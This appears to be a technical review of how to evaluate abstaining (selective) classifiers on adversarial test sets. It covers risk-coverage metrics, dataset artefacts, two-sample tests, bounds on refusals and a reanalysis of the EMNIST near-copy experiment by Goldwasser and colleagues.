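# Constructing adversarial test sets for abstaining classifiers

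## Abstaining classifiers and how their errors are counted

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a picture of handwriting or a diagnosis for a scan. An abstaining classifier can also decline to answer, and the input then goes to a person or a slower system. Chi-Keung Chow worked on the idea in 1957 for character recognition. Other names for it now include selective classification and classification with a reject option, where rejecting an input means the same as abstaining on it.

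An adversarial test set is a set of inputs chosen or altered to make a classifier get them wrong. An ordinary classifier is easy to score on such a set because it labels every input either correctly or incorrectly. An abstaining classifier can also refuse to label an input, so its score depends on how refusals are counted. A classifier that refuses every strange-looking input may make almost no errors on a very hard test set. This could be because it handles difficulty well or because the difficult inputs were easy to spot.

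*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) represents an abstaining classifier as a pair (h, S), where h is an ordinary classifier that labels every possible input and S is a set of inputs. The system outputs h(x) if x is in S and a refusal otherwise. The rejector is the part of the system that decides whether x is in S. The same classifier can be paired with many different rejectors, and h may be wrong on many inputs outside S without anyone seeing it.

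### How a rejector decides

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) names ambiguity and novelty as the two broad reasons for a classifier to abstain. An input is ambiguous when it falls in a region where the classifier has not captured the relation between inputs and labels, for instance because two classes overlap there. It is novel when it differs too much from the training data. Common rejectors mainly address one reason or the other.

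Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. The simplest rejector takes the largest of these numbers as the classifier's confidence and abstains when it falls below a threshold.

Chow's rule sets the threshold for refusing to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a refusal, with c below one half. If the most probable class has probability p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for answering and c for refusing. The best policy is therefore to refuse when p is below 1 − c, and at exactly 1 − c the two choices are equally good. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers once the top probability exceeds 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. The rule assumes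 true probabilities, but a softmax supplies only estimates, and neural networks are often overconfident.

Sometimes nobody can set c, because doing so would mean weighing harm to a patient's health against a doctor's time. One can then cap the error rate among answered inputs and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of inputs to answer and make as few errors as possible. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both versions lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which orders inputs by expected error and rejects those above a cutoff, with a weighted coin toss for inputs exactly at the cutoff if needed. Building a rejector therefore involves two tasks, ordering the inputs correctly and choosing the cutoff.

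Another approach is to train the rejector together with the classifier. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) does this with a network whose shared body feeds three output heads. The prediction head outputs the label. The selection head outputs a number g between 0 and 1, and the system answers only if g exceeds 0.5. The designer sets a target coverage, the share of inputs the system should answer. Training minimises the error on the inputs that the selection head accepts, plus a penalty of 32 times the squared shortfall if coverage falls below the target. With only these two heads, the network would focus on a convenient subset of the training set before it had learned good low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong subset. The third head prevents this by learning to label every training input. It counts for half of the training objective and is not used after training.

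Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. With no refusals, the error was 6.79%. At 90% coverage, SelectiveNet's error was 2.43%, against 2.89% for a softmax threshold. At 70% coverage, the errors were 0.32% and 0.42%. Thresholds set on training images did not reliably give the intended coverage on test images. With a target of 75%, the softmax rule answered 64% of the test images and SelectiveNet answered 80%. Resetting the threshold on fresh unlabelled images so that the target share passes corrects this.

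A rejector can also measure how far an input lies from the training data and refuse whatever is too far away. In its pure form, it filters inputs before they reach the classifier and makes no use of the classifier itself, so it suits novel inputs but is nearly useless for ambiguous ones. Many versions instead measure distance inside the network. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) took the internal features of a CIFAR-10 classifier and computed each image's distance from the average of its predicted class. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.923 and the distance reached 0.822. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly drawn right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results come from one training run on ordinary test images, which contain little novelty for a distance measure to detect.

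One score rarely works well both for choosing which answers to trust and for detecting that no answer on the list is right. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the top score with the gap between the top two scores in systems that rank possible answers. For Exomiser, a tool that ranks candidate genes from a patient's symptoms, accuracy was 29.0% on a tenth of the ultra-rare cases selected by the gap, against 13.3% overall, while the top score was no use as a filter. But on a document-retrieval task, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that the list held no right answer. Subtracting the runner-up's score removes whatever raises or lowers all the scores together, and that shared level is often the best clue that nothing on the list fits.

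### Coverage and selective error on ten inputs

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective error is the share of *answered* inputs that it gets wrong. Suppose ten test inputs are ranked by confidence, and h is wrong about the fourth, eighth and tenth. Each step down in the threshold admits one more input.

| Inputs answered | Top probability of the last one admitted | Its answer | Coverage | Selective error | Accepted errors as a share of all ten |
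|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.84 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.79 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.62 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

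The risk–coverage curve plots selective error against coverage. It need not rise smoothly. In this example, it jumps at the fourth input, which the classifier gets wrong, and then falls as correct answers follow. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule answers the first six inputs and refuses the other four. Its one error and four refusals give a total loss of 1.8, compared with 3 for answering everything.

The curve depends only on how the confidences order the inputs. Rescaling the confidences without changing that order leaves the curve unchanged, which is why Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, find that the usual corrections for overconfidence do little to improve abstention. Reordering the inputs can lower the curve only so far. Since h is right about seven inputs, a system that answers eight must get at least one wrong, so the lowest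 possible selective error at 80% coverage is 12.5%. The table shows 25%, and the difference is due to the ranking.

Accuracy on the answered inputs cannot exceed the classifier's overall accuracy divided by its coverage. Jiang and colleagues use this ceiling as a first check. Eight small language models ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first in at most 4.6% of cases, so at 10% coverage even a perfect rejector could not raise accuracy on the answered cases above 46%. Jiang and colleagues also proved that one cannot determine which of two rejectors is better from confidence scores alone, even knowing the classifier's overall accuracy, so comparing rejectors requires a labeled test set.

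### Two ways to average over thresholds

Whole risk–coverage curves are awkward to compare, so researchers summarize each one with a single number, usually the area under the curve (AURC). On a finite test set, AURC is the mean of the selective errors at every possible cut, which is 0.153 for the data in the table. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective error when coverage is picked at random.

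Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to how heavily this mean weights confident mistakes. An error near the top of the list counts in almost every selective error, including the first few, which are averaged over very few inputs. Among ten inputs, an error in first place adds 0.293 to AURC and an error in last place adds 0.01, a ratio of 29 to 1. For large test sets, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives each error's weight as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs that are less confident. This weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the list and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it grows without bound as G approaches 1.

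Their replacement is AUGRC, the area under the *generalised* risk–coverage curve, which averages the last column of the table. Each entry is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, so the denominator stays the same at every cut. The mean is 0.11. An error in first place now counts ten times as much as one in last place, because an error's weight is proportional to the number of cuts at which the system accepts it.

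Choosing between AURC and AUGRC can change which classifier scores better. Suppose two classifiers each rank ten inputs from most to least confident. Classifier A is wrong about the first and last inputs in its ranking, and classifier B about the fourth, fifth and sixth in its own. A is more accurate (80% against 70%) and ranks its mistakes better (an AUROC of 0.50 against 0.43). Lower is better for both AURC and AUGRC. B has the better AURC (0.259 against 0.303) because A's most confident prediction is wrong, but A has the better AUGRC (0.11 against 0.18).

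Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10, the worse of two systems scored better on AURC, largely because a handful of the better system's 446 errors were made with very high confidence. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

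AUGRC has a convenient formula as well. With accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The second term is the AUGRC under a perfect ranking, and the first is the amount an imperfect ranking adds. AUGRC and AUROC therefore put two systems of equal accuracy in the same order. On ten inputs the formula gives 0.095, while the plain mean gave 0.11. The difference is a rounding effect that shrinks as the test set grows.

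AURC can still be useful for some purposes. If a system will answer only the 10% of inputs it is most confident about, classifier A's first mistake matters a great deal, because A is wrong every time at 10% coverage. Traub and colleagues still use selective error to judge a system at a fixed threshold, and object only to averaging it. AURC remains widely used, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes it as a popular summary. Estimates of AURC from small test sets are likely to be noisy, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) discusses.

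### Three denominators

Most apparent disagreements about how well an abstaining classifier did arise because people divide its errors by different totals. In the earlier ten-input example, the system answers eight inputs at a threshold of 0.7 and gets two wrong. If a tester altered inputs 4, 8, 9 and 10 to make them hard, those two errors are 20% of all inputs, 25% of answered inputs, 50% of hard inputs and 100% of the hard inputs that the system answered. All four figures correctly describe the same behaviour.

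These error rates also respond differently to padding. If a tester adds ninety images of pure noise and the system refuses them all, errors as a share of all inputs fall from 20% to 2%, although the system has not improved. Selective error stays at 25%, and coverage drops from 80% to 8%. If the tester classifies the noise as "hard", the error rate on hard inputs also falls, from 50% to about 2%. If the tester instead adds ninety easy photographs that the system labels correctly, selective error falls to 2%, and only the error rate on hard inputs stays the same.

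A classifier that refuses every input has zero error over all inputs, so an error rate means very little without a refusal rate. Selective error, which is measured only on answered inputs, becomes zero divided by zero. Gogulapati leaves it undefined, while Rabanser and Papernot set the accuracy to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues count errors over all inputs but also require few refusals on ordinary inputs, so that a classifier cannot succeed by refusing everything.

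Comparisons between systems can be misleading in a similar way, because two systems may return answers for different inputs. In the rare-disease study, one large language model scored 18.6% without step-by-step reasoning and 22.4% with it, a gain of 3.8 points. On the 849 cases where both versions returned an answer, the gain was 1.9 points.

### Why ordinary test data flatter a rejector

Let the training inputs come from a distribution P and the test inputs from a distribution Q. Most work on abstention has assumed that P and Q are the same, which is when a rejector's measured performance is best. The rejector's threshold was tuned on data from P, and few inputs from P are novel, so a test on P rarely reveals that a rejector is poor at detecting novelty. Most importantly, a confident mistake affects the measured error only in proportion to how often it occurs. If h is confidently wrong about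 one input in ten thousand, the mistake barely changes the error on a test set from P, but a Q that consists only of that input gives full coverage and 100% error. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this defeats any rejector whose rule was fixed before the test, however robust it is, including SelectiveNet.

Formal guarantees have the same limit. Gogulapati's procedure certifies with 95% confidence that the error among accepted images stays below 5%, but only for future images from the same source as the calibration images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, it accepted 85% of images, with an observed error of 2.05%.

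The benchmark of Traub and colleagues illustrates the drop. For a plain softmax threshold on CIFAR-10, AUGRC (times 1,000) was 4.93 on ordinary test images and 67.9 on artificially corrupted ones. Part of that rise comes from the classifier making more mistakes, but the ranking of the rejectors can also change. On Camelyon-17, a collection of tissue images, a learned confidence score beat the softmax threshold on ordinary test data, 3.46 to 8.13, but lost to it on shifted data, 124 to 91.3. Choosing between them using data from P would therefore have selected the rejector that did worse on the shifted data.

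In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared training methods that harden image classifiers against small malicious changes to the image. Several of them raised accuracy under attack but worsened the confidence ranking, so the remaining errors were more likely to get past a rejector.

How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows nothing about the system's internals can still send it inputs and read the outputs. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, calls this a black-box attack. An attacker who knows only the classifier can compute which small change to an image will flip its label, but doesn't account for the rejector. An attacker who knows both can search directly for an input in S that h gets wrong.

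The usual names for these levels can be confusing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner use "zero-knowledge" for an adversary who attacks the classifier without knowing that there is a detector, so "zero" refers only to knowledge of the detector. Their "perfect-knowledge" adversary also has the detector's parameters. A "limited-knowledge" adversary knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data. A high detection rate against a zero-knowledge adversary is weak evidence that a detector is robust, because that adversary wasn't trying to evade it.

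## What makes a test input easy or hard to reject

A useful test set for an abstaining classifier has to meet three requirements. The correct response to each input, whether a label or a refusal, must be beyond dispute. A simple cue must not separate the hard inputs from ordinary ones. If every hard input had a grey border, for example, a rule that refuses inputs with grey borders would refuse all the hard inputs and still answer everything else. The set must also include some inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the rejector accepts, because otherwise the selective error is zero and can't be used to rank good rejectors.

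### Agreeing on the correct response

Researchers often test rejectors on "unfamiliar" images, which should contain none of the classes that the classifier knows, so that refusing is correct. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked the test sets commonly used for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They looked at 400 random images from each set and ignored the unclear ones. An object from a known class appeared in 59.5% of the Places images and 57.0% of the Species images. Sometimes the class names overlapped (*hayfield* and *hay*), and sometimes a known object was in the background.

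Test images that are marked as unknown but contain a known class hurt better classifiers most. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a strong network recognised a roadside pole, a known class, and the scoring counted its confident answer as a failure. A weaker network gave every class a low score and got credit for rejecting the image. On the Species set, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent failures were images that contained a known class.

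Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement set of 5,879 images by inspecting every image themselves and dropping the ambiguous ones. This makes the scores much easier to trust, but ambiguity is one of the two main reasons to abstain, and a set without ambiguous images can only test whether a rejector detects novelty. Wrong labels cause similar trouble when a tester filters a large collection for a classifier's mistakes.

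### Measuring cheap cues with a distinguisher

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs differ in a way that a model can learn. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe it in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of inputs from the two sets and label each one only by the set it came from.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
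3. Train a distinguisher on the training part to guess which set an input came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected if both sets come from the same distribution.

If the distributions are the same, accuracy on n held-out inputs is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 held-out inputs, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. With 20,000, the standard deviation is 0.35 points. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses test sets of about that size and treats 51% accuracy as the lowest worth investigating and 60% as a sign that the two sets differ almost everywhere.

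The test can easily miss a weak cue. If the distinguisher's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the probability of detecting the difference at significance level α is about

Φ( (ε√n − ½Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a true accuracy of 52%, this gives 35% with 1,000 held-out inputs and 99% with 10,000. A more flexible distinguisher can find subtler cues, but it needs more training data and so leaves fewer inputs to hold out. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) warns of lost power when samples are few, the inputs have many dimensions and the signal is weak. Hand-checked sets of hard images often fit that description.

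Testers should report the distinguisher's accuracy as well as its statistical significance, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. Accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of inputs. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. When equal numbers of inputs come from P and Q, the best possible distinguisher has an accuracy of ½(1 + TV), so a true accuracy of 60% means that TV is at least 0.2.

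### Cues that got into real test sets

Image processing often leaves cues that make a test input easy to reject. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) fitted a simple statistical model to the colour values of individual pixels in CIFAR-10 and flagged images whose pixels were unlikely. The model had no information about objects, yet it reached an average precision of 96.8% and 99.0% on two versions of a standard set of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images were a held-out class of CIFAR-10, it scored 11%, which is close to guessing if one image in ten is unfamiliar. *CSI* (2020) found that faulty resizing had left visible noise in two popular test sets, and rebuilt them with correct resizing. On the older versions, a rejector could have scored well by detecting the noise.

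An image's original resolution leaves traces even after every image has been resized to the same dimensions. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained networks to name which of three large photo collections an image came from, with up to 92.7% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, got 84–87% on a similar trio and attributed most of that accuracy to resolution. Their networks assigned 746 to 831 of 1,000 meaningless 100 × 100 pixel textures to the collection in which small images are most common. Networks trained only on the residue left by shrinking and re-enlarging each image reached 88–89%.

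First resizing every image to a smaller intermediate size cut the accuracy to 68–72%. That is still twice chance, so either some traces survived or the collections also differ in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou think content matters little, because grouping the images by content without using source labels matched the true sources only 47% of the time. But this comparison is not quite fair, because a simple linear classifier trained on the source labels reached 67% with the same image features.

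File compression can also separate two sets. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, studied GenImage, a benchmark for detecting AI-generated images. Its real photographs are saved as JPEG, which discards detail, and its generated images as PNG, which does not. A detector trained on part of GenImage correctly classified 80.5% of a separate set of real photographs stored as PNG. This rose to 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Since these photographs were all real, compression cannot have helped by destroying traces of a generator, so the detector had partly learned to recognise JPEG. When Grommelt and colleagues equalised compression and image size in the training data, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, with less than a quarter as many training images.

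Text also contains cues that can give an input away. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight test sets for membership inference, the task of guessing whether a model was trained on a given piece of data. Simple rules that did not use the model beat the best published attacks on all eight. On one set of Wikipedia extracts, a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7% of the training texts with a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best attack. In a set of old books, one cue was that Project Gutenberg had changed its links from .htm to .html. Machine-written text can also be recognizable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that a distinguisher told benchmark text from synthetic versions of it with an AUROC above 0.78. If people write the ordinary questions in a test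 and a language model writes the hard ones, a classifier could tell them apart in the same way.

Duplicates, by contrast, make ordinary inputs easy to accept. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that as many as 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images have near-copies in the training set, and that error rates on those images were about ten times lower than on the rest. A rejector that detects near-copies will accept many ordinary test images and reject freshly collected hard ones, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

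Near-copies can also spoil the two-sample test. If a hard set consists of small variations on a few originals, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' letter-recognition experiment, a random split puts near-copies in both parts and the distinguisher can memorise them. All copies of an original should go in the same part. When Das and colleagues ran a similar check on book extracts, keeping each author's work in one part, their classifier's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.803.

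A tester who cannot remove a cue can sometimes still measure how much it helps. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats each audit with a "blind" model trained on entirely different data, and counts only the accuracy above that baseline as evidence. A test of abstention can do the same by letting a distinguisher with no access to the classifier choose which inputs to refuse, and comparing it with the real rejector at the same refusal rate on ordinary inputs. If the two do equally well, the rejector's score is no evidence that it can detect mistakes.

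### Why accuracy near chance does not prove that two sets are the same

A distinguisher may score near 50% because it is weak or had too little data. But even a good one can score near 50% when some inputs contain a useful cue, because accuracy is an average over all inputs. Das and colleagues give an example from LAION-MI, a set of captioned images. Its builders had trained a distinguisher on the captions and kept a subset in which the two groups were hard to tell apart on average. But one group's captions had gone through a translation program that never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space. By searching for short strings of characters, Das and colleagues flagged 8.9% of the other group at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

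On equal numbers of inputs from each group, that rule is right only 54% of the time. But if the group it flags were the hard one, a rejector could use the rule to refuse about one in eleven hard inputs with almost no loss of coverage. Testers should therefore also report how many hard inputs the distinguisher catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also use the birthday paradox to derive a theoretical limit on distinguishing P from Q. Suppose that P and Q are either both uniform over all possible inputs, or each uniform over a different random half of them. With far fewer samples than the square root of the number of possible inputs, there will probably be no repeats in either case, and nothing else could reveal which case holds. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28 × 28 greyscale images, so exact repeats will not occur by chance. Distinguishers work in practice because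 real sets usually differ in patterns that many inputs share, but they miss other kinds of differences.

### How much of a test set a rejector can refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two limits on refusals in their Lemma 4.1. Write R_P for the share of inputs from P that the rejector refuses and R_Q for the share from Q. The first limit is

R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q).

One can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and then changing it with probability TV(P, Q). If the rejector refuses the final input, either it would have refused the original or the input was changed. The probability that it refuses an input from Q is therefore at most the probability that it refuses one from P plus TV(P, Q).

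The second limit covers inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P. Adding up Q(x) over all the refused inputs of this kind gives

Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ ΛP(x) ≤ Λ · R_P.

The first step replaces each Q(x) with something at least as large, and the second holds because these inputs are a subset of those the rejector refuses. A rejector that rarely refuses ordinary inputs therefore cannot refuse many test inputs, except those that are far more common in the test set than in training.

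The second limit can be much tighter. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns which mushrooms are edible from 100 equally common species. If the test set contains nine of those species and one new one, in equal numbers, the total variation distance is 0.91. Under the first limit, a rejector that never refuses a training species could therefore refuse up to 91% of the test set. But each familiar species is only ten times as common in the test set as in training. With R_P = 0 and Λ = 10, the rejector must answer all inputs from those nine species under the second limit, so it can refuse at most the 10% of inputs that belong to the new species.

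Now suppose the test set contains only the classifier's errors, in the same proportions as under P. If the classifier's error rate is e, every input in the set is 1/e times as common under Q as under P. So Λ = 1/e, and R_Q ≤ R_P / e. With an error rate of 2%, a rejector that refuses 0.5% of ordinary inputs can refuse at most 25% of this set, so at least 75% of the set gets a wrong answer. The first limit on refusals is much looser, at 98.5%, because the total variation distance is 0.98.

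Suppose a classifier gets 2% of ordinary inputs wrong, and a test set contains only such errors. A rejector that refuses 2% of ordinary inputs could refuse the whole test set, but only if it refused exactly the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Someone who knew where the errors lie could build this rejector. They could also distinguish test inputs from ordinary ones with 99% accuracy, given equal numbers of each, by guessing "test set" whenever the classifier is wrong. A distinguisher trained on the inputs alone might do no better than chance, because it would have to learn where the classifier fails.

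A test set made only of errors has to differ from ordinary data, so a large distance between P and Q is not a defect in itself. A good rejector should be able to detect that difference. The set tests whether the rejector can identify inputs the classifier gets wrong, as long as it can't pick them out by a border, file format or date.

### Mixing errors with ordinary inputs

Errors that a rejector accepts are fairly easy to find once the data change. Rabanser and Papernot applied shears, rotations and translations to a simple two-class problem, and also tested a cancer classifier on images from a different hospital. In both cases, selective classifiers accepted wrong answers with high confidence, and the gap between their ranking of inputs and a perfect ranking grew with the size of the shift. If a rejector accepts no errors in a test, the test set may be too small. Even if it rejects all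 300 hard inputs in a set, its true acceptance rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

If a test set contains only inputs that the classifier gets wrong, the selective error is 100% whenever the rejector accepts any of them, so testers usually mix in ordinary inputs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of ordinary inputs, and its rejector accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the system gives 7,840 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so its selective error is 60/7,900, or 0.76%. The table shows what happens when the tester replaces half of the inputs.

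| Test set | Coverage | Selective error | Accepted errors as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs only | 79% | 0.76% | 0.6% |
| Half ordinary, half randomly chosen known errors | 54.5% | 28% | 15.3% |
| Half ordinary, half errors that the rejector accepts | 89.5% | 56% | 50.3% |

The classifier and the rejector are the same in every row. In the last row, the tester replaced half of the set with errors that the rejector was already known to accept, so the 56% is almost entirely a result of that choice. The result shows that such errors exist, but not how common they are. Coverage is also highest in that row, so a reader who looked only at coverage might think this test was the easiest.

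The share of errors in the test set matters as much as how the tester chose them. With randomly chosen errors, the selective error is 4.8% if errors make up a tenth of the set and 77.5% if they make up nine tenths. A better rejector can therefore look worse if its test set contains a larger share of errors. A rejector that accepts only 10% of errors and 80% of correct answers has a selective error of 53.5% on a set that is nine-tenths errors, nearly twice the 28% that the weaker rejector gets on a set split evenly between errors and correct answers.

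Testers should therefore report results separately for each component, along with its share of the set. Let m be the share of added errors and a the share of them that the rejector accepts. Let C be the coverage on ordinary inputs, and r the accepted errors there as a share of all ordinary inputs. For any mixture,

selective error = ((1 − m)r + ma) / ((1 − m)C + ma).

With C, r and a, a reader can calculate the selective error for any mixture they expect to meet, which a single pooled figure does not allow. Pooling can also hide a component on which a system fails completely. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested one detection score on images from seven generators. The pooled AUROC was 0.69, but the figures for single generators ranged from 0.41, which is worse than guessing, to 0.93.

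## Test sets built from the classifier's own mistakes

A tester who needs errors that a rejector accepts can find a few and copy them. Goldwasser and colleagues did this with handwritten letters, in four steps:

1. Train the classifier h on inputs from P, and hold back some labelled inputs.
2. Run h on the held-back inputs and pick out a few that it gets wrong.
3. Make many copies of each one, with changes too small for a person to notice.
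4. Mix the copies with fresh inputs from P.

The test set includes fresh inputs so that a system can't do well by refusing everything. A black-box attacker can also find the mistakes, because this requires only the outputs of the classifier h.

### Why one accepted mistake is enough

A rejector whose rule was fixed before the test cannot adjust to repeated inputs. If copies of one accepted mistake x make up a share m of the test set, at least a share m of the answers are accepted errors. A rejector that accepts x half the time only halves this minimum. Tiny changes to the copies barely move the confidence score, so the copies are still accepted unless x was already close to the threshold.

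A better rejector makes x harder to find. If a share r of ordinary inputs are accepted mistakes, an attacker who tries ordinary inputs at random needs 1/r attempts on average, which is 167 when r is 0.6% and 5,000 when r is 0.02%. But the attacker has to find x only once and can then reuse it without limit. To stop the attack, the defender has to change the rule after seeing the incoming inputs, for instance by blocking repeated images.

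Spammers already work this way. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese social media sites and found 4,353 pornographic advertisements that got past at least one automatic filter. One of them appeared 4,171 times, posted by 251 users. But spammers more often altered a picture than reposted it exactly, and only 5% of the images from one site and 32% from the other appeared more than once. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of a single picture, disguised with noise, blur, colour changes or covering patches.

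### The EMNIST experiment

EMNIST is a collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten characters. Goldwasser and colleagues chose eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). They used 7,000 images of each for training, or 56,000 in all, and reserved another 3,000 of each. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, and a small neural network. The forest misclassified 3.6% of ordinary test letters and the network misclassified 1.3%.

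To build the mistake set, the simulated attacker ran h on the reserved images and took the first misclassified image for each letter. The attacker then made 3,000 near-copies of each of these eight images, changing the brightness of one pixel per copy by at most 4 levels out of 256. Each image has at least 3,136 possible near-copies, since each of its 784 pixels allows at least four such changes. The 24,000 near-copies and the 24,000 reserved images formed a test set of 48,000.

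A second test set had the same ordinary half, but its other half contained upper-case versions of the same letters. An upper-case A counts as the same class as a lower-case one, so every image still has a correct label. The two sets are hard for different reasons. A single upper-case letter can look unfamiliar, whereas each near-copy of a lower-case letter in the first set looks ordinary and only the presence of 3,000 of them is unusual.

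Goldwasser and colleagues then trained SelectiveNet on the lower-case letters, with a target coverage of 70%, and reported these results:

| Test images | Share rejected | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters (P) | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half ordinary, half upper-case | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half ordinary, half near-copies of mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet rejected many more images when the set contained upper-case letters, and made few errors. Near-copies hardly changed its rejection rate. Assuming it rejected the ordinary half of each set at the same 21.08% rate as images from P, it rejected 70.7% of the upper-case letters but only 27.0% of the near-copies. Goldwasser and colleagues write that almost all the images it rejected from the set with upper-case letters were upper-case, but under the same assumption 23% of them were lower-case.

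SelectiveNet answered 79% of ordinary letters, more than its 70% target. It also exceeded its target in Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests on CIFAR-10. Resetting the threshold to meet the 70% target would have rejected another 9% of ordinary letters, and perhaps some of the eight mistakes.

### What the 76.78% measures

Goldwasser and colleagues define the error rate in two ways. In their theorems, they divide the number of errors on accepted inputs by all test inputs, while in the plots of their own method they divide it by accepted inputs only. They do not state which definition they use for SelectiveNet, and its error rate of 76.78% is too high for either.

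SelectiveNet answered 75.96% of the 48,000 images, or about 36,460. If it answered ordinary letters at the same rate as on P, about 18,940 of those answers were for the ordinary half. That leaves 17,520 answered near-copies. Even if it got every one of them wrong, the possible error rates are limited:

| Accepted errors divided by | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|
| All 48,000 images | 36.5% |
| All answered images | 48.1% |
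| All 24,000 near-copies | 73.0% |
| Answered near-copies | 100% |

The limit for all answered images depends little on how the refusals were split. Even if SelectiveNet had answered all 24,000 near-copies and got them all wrong, its selective error would have been only about 66%, given almost no errors on ordinary letters.

The 76.78% may be the error rate among answered near-copies. SelectiveNet would then have labelled nearly a quarter of them correctly, which conflicts with the statement by Goldwasser and colleagues that it errs on all the adversarial examples. The figure may instead be a share of all near-copies. Every answered near-copy would then be wrong, as they state, but SelectiveNet would have to have rejected 24.9% of the ordinary half instead of 21.08%. This difference could arise if the results for P came from images SelectiveNet had trained on, since networks are usually more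 confident on those.

On these two readings, SelectiveNet accepted and mislabelled between 56% and 77% of the near-copies. Either rate is a severe failure, but the 76.78% is not comparable with selective errors from other experiments.

### 24,000 images, eight mistakes

The near-copies of one letter will nearly all get the same response, so they provide little more information than the original. A standard formula for clustered data gives the effective sample size as

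n / (1 + (k − 1)w),

where n is the number of images, k is the number of copies per original and w is the correlation between the outcomes of two copies of the same original. With n = 24,000 and k = 3,000, this comes to 8 if copies always get the same response, and only 16 if w is 0.5.

Suppose a rejector accepts every copy of six originals and rejects every copy of the other two. Treating the images as independent gives an acceptance rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.5% to 75.5%. Treating only the eight originals as independent gives an interval from 35% to 97%. A single illegible or wrongly labelled original would also spoil 3,000 images.

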